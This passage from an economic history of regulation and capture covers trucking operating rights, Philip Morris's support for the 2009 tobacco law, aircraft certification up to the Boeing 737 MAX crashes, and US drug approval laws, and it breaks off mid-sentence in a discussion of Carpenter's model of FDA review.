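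Nelson (1965), in *The Effects of Entry Control in Surface Transport*, puts the number of existing carriers at 40,000, less than half the number of applications. Some truckers may have filed more than once. The commission also worried that people would falsely claim to have been in business, which was one reason it read the clause so strictly.

Each applicant had to prove every part of his business, including the goods he carried, and show that he had kept it going until the commission decided his case. Because most decisions came in 1941 or later, this could mean six years of records. A trucker who hauled both furniture and canned food in 1935, but lost his furniture customers in 1938, might receive a certificate for canned food alone. Gregg Cartage went bankrupt while it waited and lost its claim. According to the Robert H. Jackson Center, the Supreme Court upheld the commission's decision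 in 1942, over Justice Jackson's objection that bankruptcy was the kind of interruption the Act excused.

A government survey examined the certificates and permits held by a tenth of intercity truckers as of 1942. Nelson reports that 62 per cent could carry only particular goods. Of these truckers, excluding those with specialised equipment, about 40 per cent were limited to a single commodity or class of commodity. About a third of all the truckers were restricted in what they could carry on the return trip, and almost a tenth had to drive back empty. Small operators generally had the narrowest rights.

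The clause therefore protected large companies better than small ones, although its terms were the same for both. A large company was more likely to have kept good records and to have carried general freight in 1935. It could also buy other companies' rights later to fill the gaps in its own. Congress had intended the clause to preserve the small truckers' businesses intact, but it did not.

Newcomers had a harder time than any of them. The commission held that existing truckers should normally carry all the traffic they could handle, and it refused to count an applicant's lower rates in his favour. A safe, solvent trucker who offered to do the work for half the price could therefore lose to a competitor charging the old price.

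A permit system did not have to keep out new competitors. In 1942 Congress required permits for freight forwarders, who combine small shipments into larger ones. But it barred the commission from refusing a permit solely because the new company would compete with other forwarders, and the commission approved most applications. The main obstacle to new trucking companies was the test of public need, which gave the commission grounds to protect existing ones.

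The number of truckers under the commission's economic regulation kept falling as companies closed, merged or sold their rights. By mid-1963 there were 17,571 carriers of property.

### The price of an operating right

Governor Johnson recalled that in 1935 nobody would buy a trucking company. By the 1970s truckers were paying large sums just for the legal right to use a route. Kafoglis, then an economist at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, collected some of the prices in *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking* in 1977.

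| Operating rights | Earlier value | Sale price |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Transport, sold in 1976 | $976,000 on its books | $20.6 million |
| Eastern Freightway, sold in 1976 | $450,000 on its books | About $3.8 million |
| 43 rights sold between 1967 and 1971 | $776,800, total purchase price | $3,844,100 |

The truckers' own association estimated in 1974 that rights sold for 15 to 20 per cent of the yearly revenue they produced, so a company with $10 million in revenue would have held rights worth $1.5 million to $2 million. Most existing rights had begun under the grandfather clause, and their original owners had paid little more than the cost of proving their case.

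The 43 resales are a small sample, and they leave out rights that nobody wanted to buy. Owners had held the rights that were resold for ten years on average, and the value of those rights had grown by 13 per cent a year after inflation. But one owner paid $5,000 for a right and sold it seven years later for $1,000.

The commission approved more than 80 per cent of applications and argued that it therefore did not make rights scarce. Kafoglis answered that truckers who expected to be refused did not apply. Most of the rights the commission granted were narrow, such as permission to serve one new factory, and competitors often had no reason to object. An approval rate is therefore a poor measure of how easy it is to enter an industry.

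The sale prices are better evidence, but buyers were partly paying for things other than protection from competition. Kafoglis pointed out that a trucker might buy a right in order to join two routes and avoid a long detour, in which case the buyer was paying to escape an inefficiency that regulation had created. The prices also exclude any rent that went to employees. According to Econlib, regulated truckers paid their union drivers about 50 per cent more than comparable workers earned in other industries.

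Deregulation tested where the value of operating rights came from. Presidents Ford and Carter appointed commissioners who wanted more competition, and the Motor Carrier Act of 1980 made certificates much easier to get. The truckers' association and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, opposed the Act. The rights lost almost all their value, although the companies still had their trucks, customers and reputations. This is strong evidence that buyers had been paying for the restrictions, either to benefit from them or to get round them. A company that had bought its rights in 1976 lost most of what it had paid, while the seller kept the money.

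By 1990 there were more than 40,000 licensed carriers, over twice as many as in 1980. Rates for full truckloads fell by about 25 per cent after inflation between 1977 and 1982, though the recession of 1981 and 1982 probably caused some of the drop. Farm products, which Congress had exempted from regulation in 1935, offer a comparison that does not depend on the recession. While regulation lasted, truckers charged nearly 50 per cent more to carry cooked poultry, which was regulated, than fresh poultry, which was exempt.

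### Why Philip Morris wanted the tobacco law of 2009

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, at first strongly opposed regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By 2000, when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the FDA authority over tobacco, the company was changing its mind. It supported a bill to give the FDA that authority; the House of Representatives rejected the bill in 2004, and it returned to Congress in March 2005 (University of California, San Francisco [UCSF], 2005). President Barack Obama signed a later version, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, in June 2009.

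Philip Morris's rivals called the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, the next largest cigarette companies, opposed it. Marlboro was by far the best-selling brand, and tighter limits on advertising would make it harder for other brands to win over its smokers.

The evidence of Philip Morris's motives is unusually good because a legal settlement with the states forced the tobacco companies to release internal documents. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched these and concluded that the company supported regulation as part of a campaign to repair its reputation. Its poor image was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale.

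Mark Berlind, one of the company's lawyers, gave another motive in a 1998 memo. Landman, a critic of the industry, quotes him recommending a new regulatory system that would preserve the principle that adults may choose to take the risks of smoking. Berlind presumably feared something harsher if the company did nothing. This is close to defensive lobbying, although a bill was not necessarily about to pass.

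In a memo described in SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco*, a public relations adviser said that FDA oversight could also help Philip Morris commercially by improving its image and distinguishing it from other tobacco companies. Under a plan called Project Sunrise, the company also intended to weaken the anti-smoking movement by working with some of its members and exploiting their disagreements with the rest.

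These documents show that Philip Morris acted out of self-interest, but they are weaker evidence that it wanted to keep competitors out. It would have had reason to support the law for its reputation even if it had never gained a customer from Reynolds. The documents also predate the bill that became law, so they cannot show why Congress chose the cut-off date.

Public-health groups, including the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the American Cancer Society, supported the same law. Smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, yet no federal agency could control what went into a cigarette. The Act gave the FDA that power. It also banned sweet and fruit-flavoured cigarettes (though not menthol), stopped companies from labelling cigarettes "light" or "mild", and restricted marketing to children. The groups could favour these measures without trusting Philip Morris, whose support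 probably made the law easier to pass.

Some researchers thought the groups were conceding too much. Philip Morris's market research had found that 63 per cent of the public expected FDA regulation to make people think cigarettes could be safe. Ruth Malone, one of the two researchers who searched the documents, warned that a bill acceptable to the company might unintentionally help the industry and harm public health, UCSF reported.

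### The cut-off date of 15 February 2007

The Act let companies keep selling any tobacco product that was on the American market on 15 February 2007, the day its sponsors introduced the bill. The maker of a later product can ask the FDA to find it "substantially equivalent" to an older one, meaning that it has the same characteristics or that any differences raise no new questions of public health. A cigarette much like a 2007 cigarette can therefore be sold without anyone showing that it is safe.

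A company selling a genuinely new product has to pass a much harder test, showing that its sale would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the smokers who might switch or quit against the people, especially teenagers, who might take up nicotine because of the product. Ordinary Marlboros are exempt from this test, which they would almost certainly fail.

The rivals' prediction of a Marlboro monopoly did not come true. Philip Morris sold about half of the country's cigarettes when the Act passed, and somewhat less than half by the mid-2020s. Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015 and became a larger competitor. However, a law that made it hard to challenge the leading brand would tend to keep market shares stable, not necessarily increase the leader's share. Brand loyalty could also have kept shares stable without any law, and because cigarette sales were shrinking,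 few newcomers would have wanted to enter.

The cut-off date had much more effect on electronic cigarettes, which were only just reaching the United States in 2007, so almost none could qualify as an older product or as equivalent to one. The FDA extended the Act to e-cigarettes in 2016, and a court later set a deadline of 9 September 2020 for companies to apply for authorisation of those already on sale. Companies applied for about 6.5 million products, many of them nicotine liquids from small makers that differed only in flavour or strength.

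By July 2025 the FDA had authorised 39 e-cigarette products, from only four companies: Reynolds, NJOY, Logic and Juul. Reynolds had opposed the 2009 Act, arguing that it favoured its biggest competitor, but it could afford the scientific studies required for an application. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, bought NJOY in 2023 for about $2.75 billion, after the FDA had authorised NJOY's main product. The deal resembles a trucker's purchase of operating rights, although Altria was also buying a brand and its technology.

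The grandfather clause does not explain every refusal. More than a quarter of American high-school students reported using e-cigarettes in 2019, and the FDA rejected many flavoured products because their makers had not shown that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed the risk to the young. A regulator that gave no weight to Philip Morris's interests might have done the same. The refusals also kept out fewer competitors than one would expect from the figures, because shops went on selling many unauthorised e-cigarettes.

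The clause explains why the burden of proof fell on e-cigarettes, which are probably less harmful than smoking, and not on cigarettes already on the market in 2007. But the FDA can still set standards that older products must meet. In January 2025 it proposed limiting the nicotine in all cigarettes, including established brands such as Marlboro, to a level too low to keep people addicted.

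## Aircraft safety certification, from 1926 to the Boeing 737 MAX

The aviation industry also asked for a licence that did not limit the number of competitors. Congress created it in the Air Commerce Act of 1926, twelve years before it restricted airline routes. Officials judged whether a plane was fit to fly and whether a pilot could fly it, but not whether the public needed more planes or pilots. Wallin notes that Congress kept the safety rules when it deregulated routes and fares in 1978.

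### Why the industry wanted federal rules

In the early 1920s most Americans who flew for a living needed no licence for themselves or their planes. After the First World War a surplus army training plane cost about $300, according to Watner's *Chaos in the Air?*, an essay hostile to government regulation. Pilots known as barnstormers or gypsies flew these planes from town to town, performing stunts and selling rides for as little as 50 cents.

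A crash by a gypsy pilot could frighten passengers away from other operators. The industry's trade body, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, counted about 1,200 civilian planes in 1922, half of them run by established companies. Time's *Dangerous Gypsies* reports that those companies had 12 accidents and seven injuries that year, while the gypsies had 122 accidents and 100 injuries. If the gypsies flew the other 600 planes, they had about one accident for every five planes, and the companies had one for every 50. The chamber asked Congress to act. But it had an obvious interest in showing this contrast, and the figures don't account for how far each group flew.

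Operators also struggled to find affordable insurance. In 1920 five insurers formed an association to collect pilots' records. It arranged for Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation in Chicago, to keep registers of pilots and aircraft and issue certificates of airworthiness. Few people used this private scheme. By mid-1923 the laboratory had certified 39 pilots and ten aircraft, and the association disbanded in 1926 after heavy losses. Watner reports that the Aero Club of America did better, with 3,544 licensed aviators by 1919, but it could do little to an unsafe pilot except ban him from its competitions. These failures help explain why operators wanted a compulsory scheme, though it is less clear that the insurers lobbied for one.

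Another reason for a federal law was to replace a patchwork of state and local rules. Connecticut licensed aircraft, Los Angeles County licensed pilots, and New York City banned flying below 2,000 feet. A proposal in Grand Rapids, Michigan, would have imposed a $10 fine on any pilot who fell out of his plane. The Act did not entirely solve this problem. In 1930 Clarence Young, the official in charge of aviation, was still complaining that conflicting state and local laws were "impeding the industry", according to Time's *The Industry*.

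Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, considers this not quite accurate. Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, traces the remark to a letter of 30 December 1921 to a congressman who wanted a comment for a speech. Lee calls it hyperbole because Hoover certainly knew of other industries interested in regulation. Two months later, Hoover chaired the first radio conference, where Westinghouse suggested capping the number of stations. Still, the remark shows that a request for regulation already seemed unusual in 1921, and a similar request surprised Senator Durbin a century later.

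Aviation was also less united than Hoover implied. Aviation Week (1925), then called *Aviation*, warned manufacturers and operators that strict regulation might seriously affect commercial flying. Downs describes manufacturers who distrusted each other and a lobby that often could not agree on what to do. After several bills failed, President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which heard 99 witnesses and recommended a new bureau in the Commerce Department. Coolidge bluntly told congressional leaders that he wanted the board's report turned into law. The historian Nick Komons gave Coolidge's political skill much of the credit for the Act, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*.

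William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer who had been a flying instructor during the war, wrote much of the House bill. He had also been general counsel of National Air Transport, an airmail company, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety today. He then became the first official to run the new system. The Act gave him little power to protect the industry from newcomers, even though having an industry lawyer help write the law and then enforce it looks like capture from the start.

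### What the Act required

The U.S. *Air Commerce Act of 1926* instructed the Secretary of Commerce to rate aircraft for airworthiness, examine pilots and mechanics, and write air traffic rules. If he refused a certificate, the applicant had 20 days to demand a public hearing, and the refusal was invalid if the Secretary missed the Act's deadlines. He could not give anyone an exclusive right to use an airway or airport under his control.

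MacCracken issued the first regulations on 31 December 1926. According to the FAA, planes in interstate or foreign commerce now needed a licence and an identification number, and their pilots and mechanics needed licences. Government-appointed doctors examined the pilots. People already in the business had until 1 May 1927 to apply, and could carry on as before until 1 July while they waited for a decision. Many grandfather clauses, by contrast, give existing businesses a permanent exemption.

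An airline needed licensed planes and pilots, but no certificate of its own, to open a route. Negrette and Lee (1979), in *Deregulation of Air Transportation*, date federal control of entry to the 1938 Act. At a 1929 conference, as he was leaving office, MacCracken opposed putting the aviation business under government control, according to Time's *Flights & Flyers* (1929). An executive at the same conference wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission or a similar body to draw up a schedule for the industry. People could therefore support safety rules without supporting limits on competition.

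The Act brought the industry other benefits. The government would pay for beacons, charts and weather reports, although newcomers could use these as easily as anyone else. The Act also barred foreign aircraft from domestic commerce, however safe they were, which plainly restricted entry.

The main losers at home were the barnstormers. The San Diego Air & Space Museum's *All Good Things Must Come to an End* attributes their decline to the Act. Within a few years inspectors were condemning their wartime planes and enforcing a ban on commercial stunt flying. The Gates Flying Circus, which by its own records had carried at least 750,000 passengers without seriously injuring any of them, disbanded in 1929. If those records are right, the rules drove out some careful operators along with the reckless ones. The airlines probably gained few customers directly, because people who paid a dollar for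 a short flight over a field were not looking for transportation. They gained more from the public's growing confidence in flying.

### Accidents before and after

The accident figures cannot show how much safer the Act made flying, because those for 1922 count accidents while the later ones measure accidents or deaths against distance. Time's *1.66% Safer* used the Commerce Department's record for the first half of 1930 to estimate the risk for someone who flew 10,000 miles a year. These are its estimates, converted into miles:

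| Kind of flying, early 1930 | Miles per accident | Miles per death |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled airlines | About 390,000 | About 2.8 million |
| Instruction, sightseeing and other flights | About 58,000 | About 360,000 |

By this measure, other flying was nearly eight times as deadly as flying on a scheduled airline. But federal rules applied to much of that other flying too, and established companies already had fewer accidents than itinerant "gypsy" fliers in 1922. Much of the gap probably came from better maintenance, more experienced pilots and the kind of flying each group did.

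Airline safety did not improve steadily in the following decade either. Time's *Safety Upstairs* reports that airlines flew 22 million passenger miles for each passenger killed in 1933, 10 million in 1936, 22 million again in 1938 and 82 million in 1939. But only two crashes killed passengers in 1939, and nine passengers died in them. Without the Oklahoma crash, which killed seven of the nine, the figure would have been about 366 million. With so few crashes, one year's rate is weak evidence about the rules in force.

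### How a design gets its certificate today

The FAA now issues a type certificate for the design of a model and a production certificate for the factory, and each plane that leaves the factory also needs an airworthiness certificate. The first type certificate went to the Buhl Airster C-A3, a three-seat, open-cockpit biplane.

The manufacturer of a new airliner first agrees with the FAA on which rules the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force when the company applies, plus special conditions for features those rules do not yet cover. The company and the FAA then agree on how to show that the design meets each rule, which may take calculations, ground tests or test flights. The company does this work and submits the results, and FAA pilots also fly the plane. The process usually takes several years. If the design meets every rule, the FAA must issue the certificate, regardless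 of how many similar planes are already on sale.

A company that modifies an approved model can apply for an amended certificate instead. The parts it changes must generally meet current rules, but the rest can often follow older ones. Boeing won approval for the first 737 in 1967 and has been amending that certificate ever since, while a newcomer with a rival plane would have to meet current rules for the whole aircraft.

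The FAA leaves some of its checking to manufacturers' employees. The 1926 Act already let the Secretary of Commerce accept inspection reports from a manufacturer's own qualified employees. Watner quotes MacCracken telling manufacturers that government engineers would check their plans, but that "mainly we'll rely on you to comply voluntarily". For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers to approve work on its behalf. Under rules it adopted in 2005, it can instead authorise the company, which then chooses and manages the employees who act for the FAA. By the time of the MAX crashes, about 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office with a staff of about 45 oversaw them.

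There are good reasons for this arrangement. Boeing's engineers know its planes best, and the FAA would find it hard to hire enough people with the same knowledge. Boeing also loses a great deal if its planes crash. But the engineer who decides whether a doubtful test should delay a project works for the company that wants it finished.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than those on earlier 737s, and in some conditions this tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle at which the wings met the air, although the plane had two. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

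Boeing told the FAA about MCAS but later changed the software so that it could move the tail about four times as far as in the original design and act at low speed. Unaware of this change, the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training light, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

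Delegation made it harder for the FAA to notice problems with MCAS, the MAX's flight-control software. FAA engineers were at first responsible for approving MCAS, but the agency later delegated this to Boeing. The MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737. In March 2017 the FAA approved the first MAX by amending Boeing's existing certificate, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

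In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*. The two crashes killed 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and it grounded the MAX only after the second crash.

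Besides MCAS, Indonesian investigators blamed the maintenance of the Lion Air plane, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor, and the crew's handling of the emergency. But a safe design should allow for a faulty sensor and a crew of ordinary skill.

The fullest American account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Business Jet Traveler adds that one of the faulty assumptions was that pilots would react in about four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA that in a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and had judged the result catastrophic.

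Some of this was deception rather than capture, because even a regulator with no sympathy for Boeing could not have considered a test result it never saw. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Other findings point more towards capture. The committee's staff reported that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, in one case over how to protect the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. Managers can have sound reasons to overrule a specialist, but a pattern of doing so at the company's request would be hard to explain except as capture.

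### Delegation after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf at a large manufacturer, and the company may not interfere with that employee's work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of software that can move the controls without the pilot's command. Before the FAA can delegate approval of a critical new feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

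Congress's reform after the crashes left delegation in place. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX planes in 2019, and it did the same for the larger 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, alternating weeks with government inspectors. It had already renewed Boeing's broader authority for three years from June 2025.

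### How each kind of licence fails

When entry licensing keeps out a qualified competitor, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did for forty years, customers pay too much or go without. Certification fails when it lets through an unsafe product, and the people who bought it may die. Officials can make either mistake under either system, but the incentives differ. Every existing airline on a route gains if officials are strict about licensing newcomers. A manufacturer seeking certification wants leniency for its own plane and would gain if officials were strict with other manufacturers' planes.

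A captured certifier might therefore do both kinds of harm, and the amended certificate shows how one rule can contribute to both. It let Boeing avoid bringing all of an old design up to date, and it gave Boeing an advantage over any company that had to start from scratch.

The most obvious way certification can keep competitors out is by adding cost. Proving that an airliner is safe has a fixed cost, which weighs most on a company that sells few planes. But a careful manufacturer would run many of the same tests anyway, so only the extra cost is a legal barrier. A market with few manufacturers is weak evidence that certification has kept others out, because high development costs can also limit their number. The Canadian company Bombardier won approval for its C Series airliner, but developing it cost more than $5 billion, and Bombardier handed control of the project to Airbus in 2018.

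A standard can also favour one firm's design. If a rule requires a particular kind of fuel gauge, an electric plane may fail for a reason unrelated to safety. In 2017 the FAA replaced many detailed requirements for small planes with goals that a manufacturer could meet in its own way. Goals leave more room for new designs, but they also leave more to officials' judgment, and a large company has more experts to argue its case.

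Slow review does the most damage to a company with nothing else to sell. If a startup spends $10 million a month, an extra year of waiting costs it $120 million, while an established manufacturer can keep earning money from its older models. But delay does not always favour incumbents. At the end of 2025, Boeing was still waiting for approval of the smallest and largest versions of the MAX.

Different evidence would reveal each kind of failure:

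| Failure | Evidence to look for | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Entry licensing keeps out a qualified rival | Applicants who pass the safety test but lose on public need | Firms that expect a refusal do not apply |
| Certification costs too much | Firms that abandon safe designs because they cannot afford the proof | The design may have failed commercially anyway |
| A standard favours one design | Rules that specify a method where a test of results would do | Officials may know more about the risks of the familiar method |
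| Review is too slow for newcomers | Longer waits for newcomers than for incumbents with similar products | A newer design may need more study |
| Certification passes an unsafe product | Faults that the tests should have caught, hidden test results, overruled specialists | Serious accidents are rare and come late |

The last failure is the hardest to detect in time. A refused applicant can complain, but the passengers on a badly certified plane don't know about the problem until it crashes. A long run without crashes can also be misleading. The FAA approved the MAX during a period of almost 16 years, from 2009 to 2025, when no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person on board.

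Researchers could look for earlier signs by counting the faults that emerge after approval, comparing systems that FAA engineers reviewed with systems the agency left to the manufacturer. But the FAA should be reviewing the riskiest systems itself, so a simple count would probably make delegation look safer than it is.

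## Drug approval, which the industry fought

American drug makers opposed the laws of 1906, 1938 and 1962 that created the present system for approving medicines. Yet the largest companies seem to have gained from the 1962 law, while some producers who lobbied for the 1906 law got no lasting benefit from it. These outcomes don't fit the idea that established companies profit mainly from regulation they ask for.

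### The food and drug law of 1906

The Pure Food and Drug Act, which Congress passed in the same month as the Meat Inspection Act, banned adulterated and mislabelled food and drugs from trade between states. Similar bills had failed since 1890, largely because cheaper new products had divided the food trades. Makers of cream-of-tartar baking powder wanted a law that would hurt a rival powder made with alum. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted blenders to disclose what they mixed in.

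On the drug side, the main opponents were the makers of patent medicines, which often contained alcohol or opiates and were advertised directly to the public. Their trade body, the Proprietary Association, warned that a broad definition of drugs "would practically destroy the sale of proprietary remedies in the United States". Newspapers that depended on advertising from these companies sided with them. The American Medical Association wanted the law, partly because the remedies were dangerous and partly because they competed with doctors.

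*The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) tests three explanations for the Act. Congress may have been protecting consumers, who could not detect most adulteration. Producers may have backed the Act to hurt their rivals. Or officials may have pushed for it to gain power, helped by journalists who wanted readers. The official with the most to gain was Harvey Wiley, head of the Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the FDA. He tested preservatives on government employees known as the "poison squad" and supplied campaigners with analyses of patent medicines.

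The test compared the Senate's February 1906 vote on the bill that became the Act with its March 1903 vote on whether to consider a very similar bill. Between the two votes, *Collier's* magazine began an exposé of patent medicines. For each vote, Law and Libecap estimated how a senator's likelihood of voting yes varied with the producers and doctors in his state. They measured support for reform partly by the dues that residents paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol.

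| Group in the senator's state | Effect on a yes vote, 1903 | Effect on a yes vote, 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Patent-medicine makers | Less likely | No clear effect |
| Blended-whiskey makers | Less likely | No clear effect |
| Straight-whiskey makers | More likely | More likely |
| Doctors | No clear effect | More likely (weak evidence) |
| Temperance union | No clear effect | More likely |
| Large food manufacturers | No clear effect | No clear effect |

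In both votes, senators from states that made straight whiskey were about 40 percentage points more likely to vote yes. Law and Libecap concluded that all three explanations were partly right. The distillers and doctors fit the capture account, and the temperance union fits the public-interest one. Law and Libecap also credited the press and its allies in government, because the union's influence showed up only after the exposé.

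The evidence for that last step is thin. The estimates for patent medicines and the temperance union changed between the votes, but both are so imprecise that chance could explain the change. The whiskey results rest on three blending states and four straight-whiskey states, which had only 14 senators in total. Even if the press changed the vote, it did not necessarily mislead readers, since many of the remedies did contain opiates.

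The producers who had wanted the law gained little in the long run. Wiley tried to enforce it in favour of producers of straight whiskey and preservative-free food, but he resigned after a controversy over his methods. His successors were professional civil servants with no close ties to those producers. The patent-medicine makers, who had fought the law, largely escaped it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the Act did not cover false claims of a cure. Congress extended it to such claims the next year but required officials to prove fraud.

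### What the drug makers opposed in the 1930s

Under the 1906 Act, officials could act only after a product was on sale. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, had a group of officials and law professors draft a stronger law. Congress took five years to pass it. David Cavers, one of the professors, wrote the best account of the early fight, though he admitted that he was biased.

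According to Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, the industry fought hardest over enforcement. The FDA could already seize a suspect product in many places at once, which forced its maker to defend it in many courts. The Proprietary Association and the makers of Vicks and Listerine wanted to restrict this power. Patent medicine makers also wanted the Federal Trade Commission, not the FDA, to police advertising. The commission's usual penalty was an order not to repeat the offence. Other critics said the bill would make the secretary of agriculture a "czar" and take away Americans' right to treat themselves.

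The industry also drafted its own bills, one by a committee of drug trade groups and another by the Proprietary Association's lawyer. Cavers thought the companies expected some law to pass and wanted it to be narrow, which would make the bills defensive lobbying. A historian who saw only these bills might conclude that the industry had asked to be regulated.

Cavers believed that a licensing system would have protected consumers better, but that Congress would never have accepted one. Then in 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test the drug for safety. Congress responded by adding a requirement to the bill that, from 1938, companies give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company could then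 sell the drug unless the agency refused within at most 180 days.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls it "commonplace" for scholars to say that new regulatory laws follow tragedies or scandals. A tragedy can help pass a law that deals mainly with something else. In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on high drug prices. He heard that companies patented minor variations on old drugs and promoted them with exaggerated claims. A former medical director of a drug company said that other industries had to live off their successes, while drug companies "market so many of their failures".

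Manufacturers fought Kefauver's bill, especially a clause that would have made them license their patents to competitors after three years. Congress dropped that clause. The American Medical Association, which had supported the 1906 law, opposed letting the FDA judge whether a drug worked because it thought doctors should decide.

Kefauver's bill might have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of European babies. The FDA had used the 1938 law to keep the drug off the American market, but its maker's American partner had given it to doctors for trials. Congress then passed the 1962 amendments, which required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also removed the 180-day limit, so a drug could not go on sale until the FDA approved it. They gave the agency control over testing on patients and allowed companies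 to advertise only the effects they had demonstrated.

### Fewer new drugs

The number of new drugs introduced each year then fell. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single active chemical that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

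To estimate how many new drugs there would have been without the amendments, he used figures for 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. This model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he blamed the amendments for the entire drop.

Some of the missing drugs might have been useless, in which case patients were better off without them. Peltzman tested this with sales data. If exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen once they had tried it, and it should have fallen less after 1962, when the FDA checked the claims. He used the difference between the two periods to estimate how much money patients had wasted on ineffective drugs. He found that the value of the good drugs they had lost was far larger, and put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to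 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

This estimate leaves out safety, which Peltzman discussed in a separate study, so it does not count the benefit of any disaster the law prevented. It also assumes that doctors and patients soon learn whether a drug works. But many patients recover anyway, or feel better because they expect to, so a useless drug can keep selling for years. Peltzman partly answered this objection by using experts' evaluations of the drugs instead, and his conclusion did not change.

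The prediction of 41 drugs a year is also uncertain, because it comes from only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. Peltzman's model attributed this to ordinary market forces and predicted a recovery. Another possibility is that chemists had already made the easier discoveries, but a comparison with Britain counts against this being the full explanation. The United States had 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. If discoveries had become harder, both countries should have been affected. The change in the ratio implies that the United States lost about 54 per cent of its new drugs, compared with 66 per cent in the model for the same years.

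Counting drugs also gives a minor product the same weight as a breakthrough. By Peltzman's figures, the share of prescriptions that went to important new drugs a year after their introduction fell by nearly two-thirds, from 1.58 per cent to 0.57 per cent. Those figures leave out oral contraceptives and diuretics (drugs that make the body shed water). With those included, the share fell by only a third, from 1.77 per cent to 1.18 per cent. Peltzman replied that these successful drugs came from work done before the amendments.

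### Small firms lost most

The loss of new drugs hurt some companies more than others. In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas (1990) compared American drug companies of different sizes, measured by research spending. He used trends in British research productivity to separate the effect of FDA regulation from other changes. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest suffered only moderate reductions, which were more than offset by the extra sales they gained from weaker competition.

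Britain is an imperfect control because, as Peltzman pointed out, most new British drugs came from companies with large American sales, which might drop a drug altogether if FDA approval cost too much. The comparison would then understate the effect of American regulation, but this would not obviously explain the gap between large and small companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, also found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies, and named regulation as a major cause of the rising cost and risk of innovation.

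Approval rules can also protect established drugs from cheaper copies. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that after the government eased the rules for generic drugs in 2017, many more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell.

### How a neutral regulator can favour large firms

Stigler recommended inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects. By that reasoning, an advantage for large drug companies would be evidence that they had captured the FDA. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) uses a mathematical model to show that this inference can fail.

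In the model, officials want to protect their reputation for keeping people safe. Approving a dangerous drug does lasting damage to that reputation, even if they recall it later, so they have a reason to wait for more evidence. But delay angers patients who need a drug under review, so officials approve it once it looks safe enough that the benefit of approval outweighs the value of waiting.

Officials already know something about a company that has submitted many drugs, so they start with less uncertainty about its next one. After t months of review, their remaining uncertainty is

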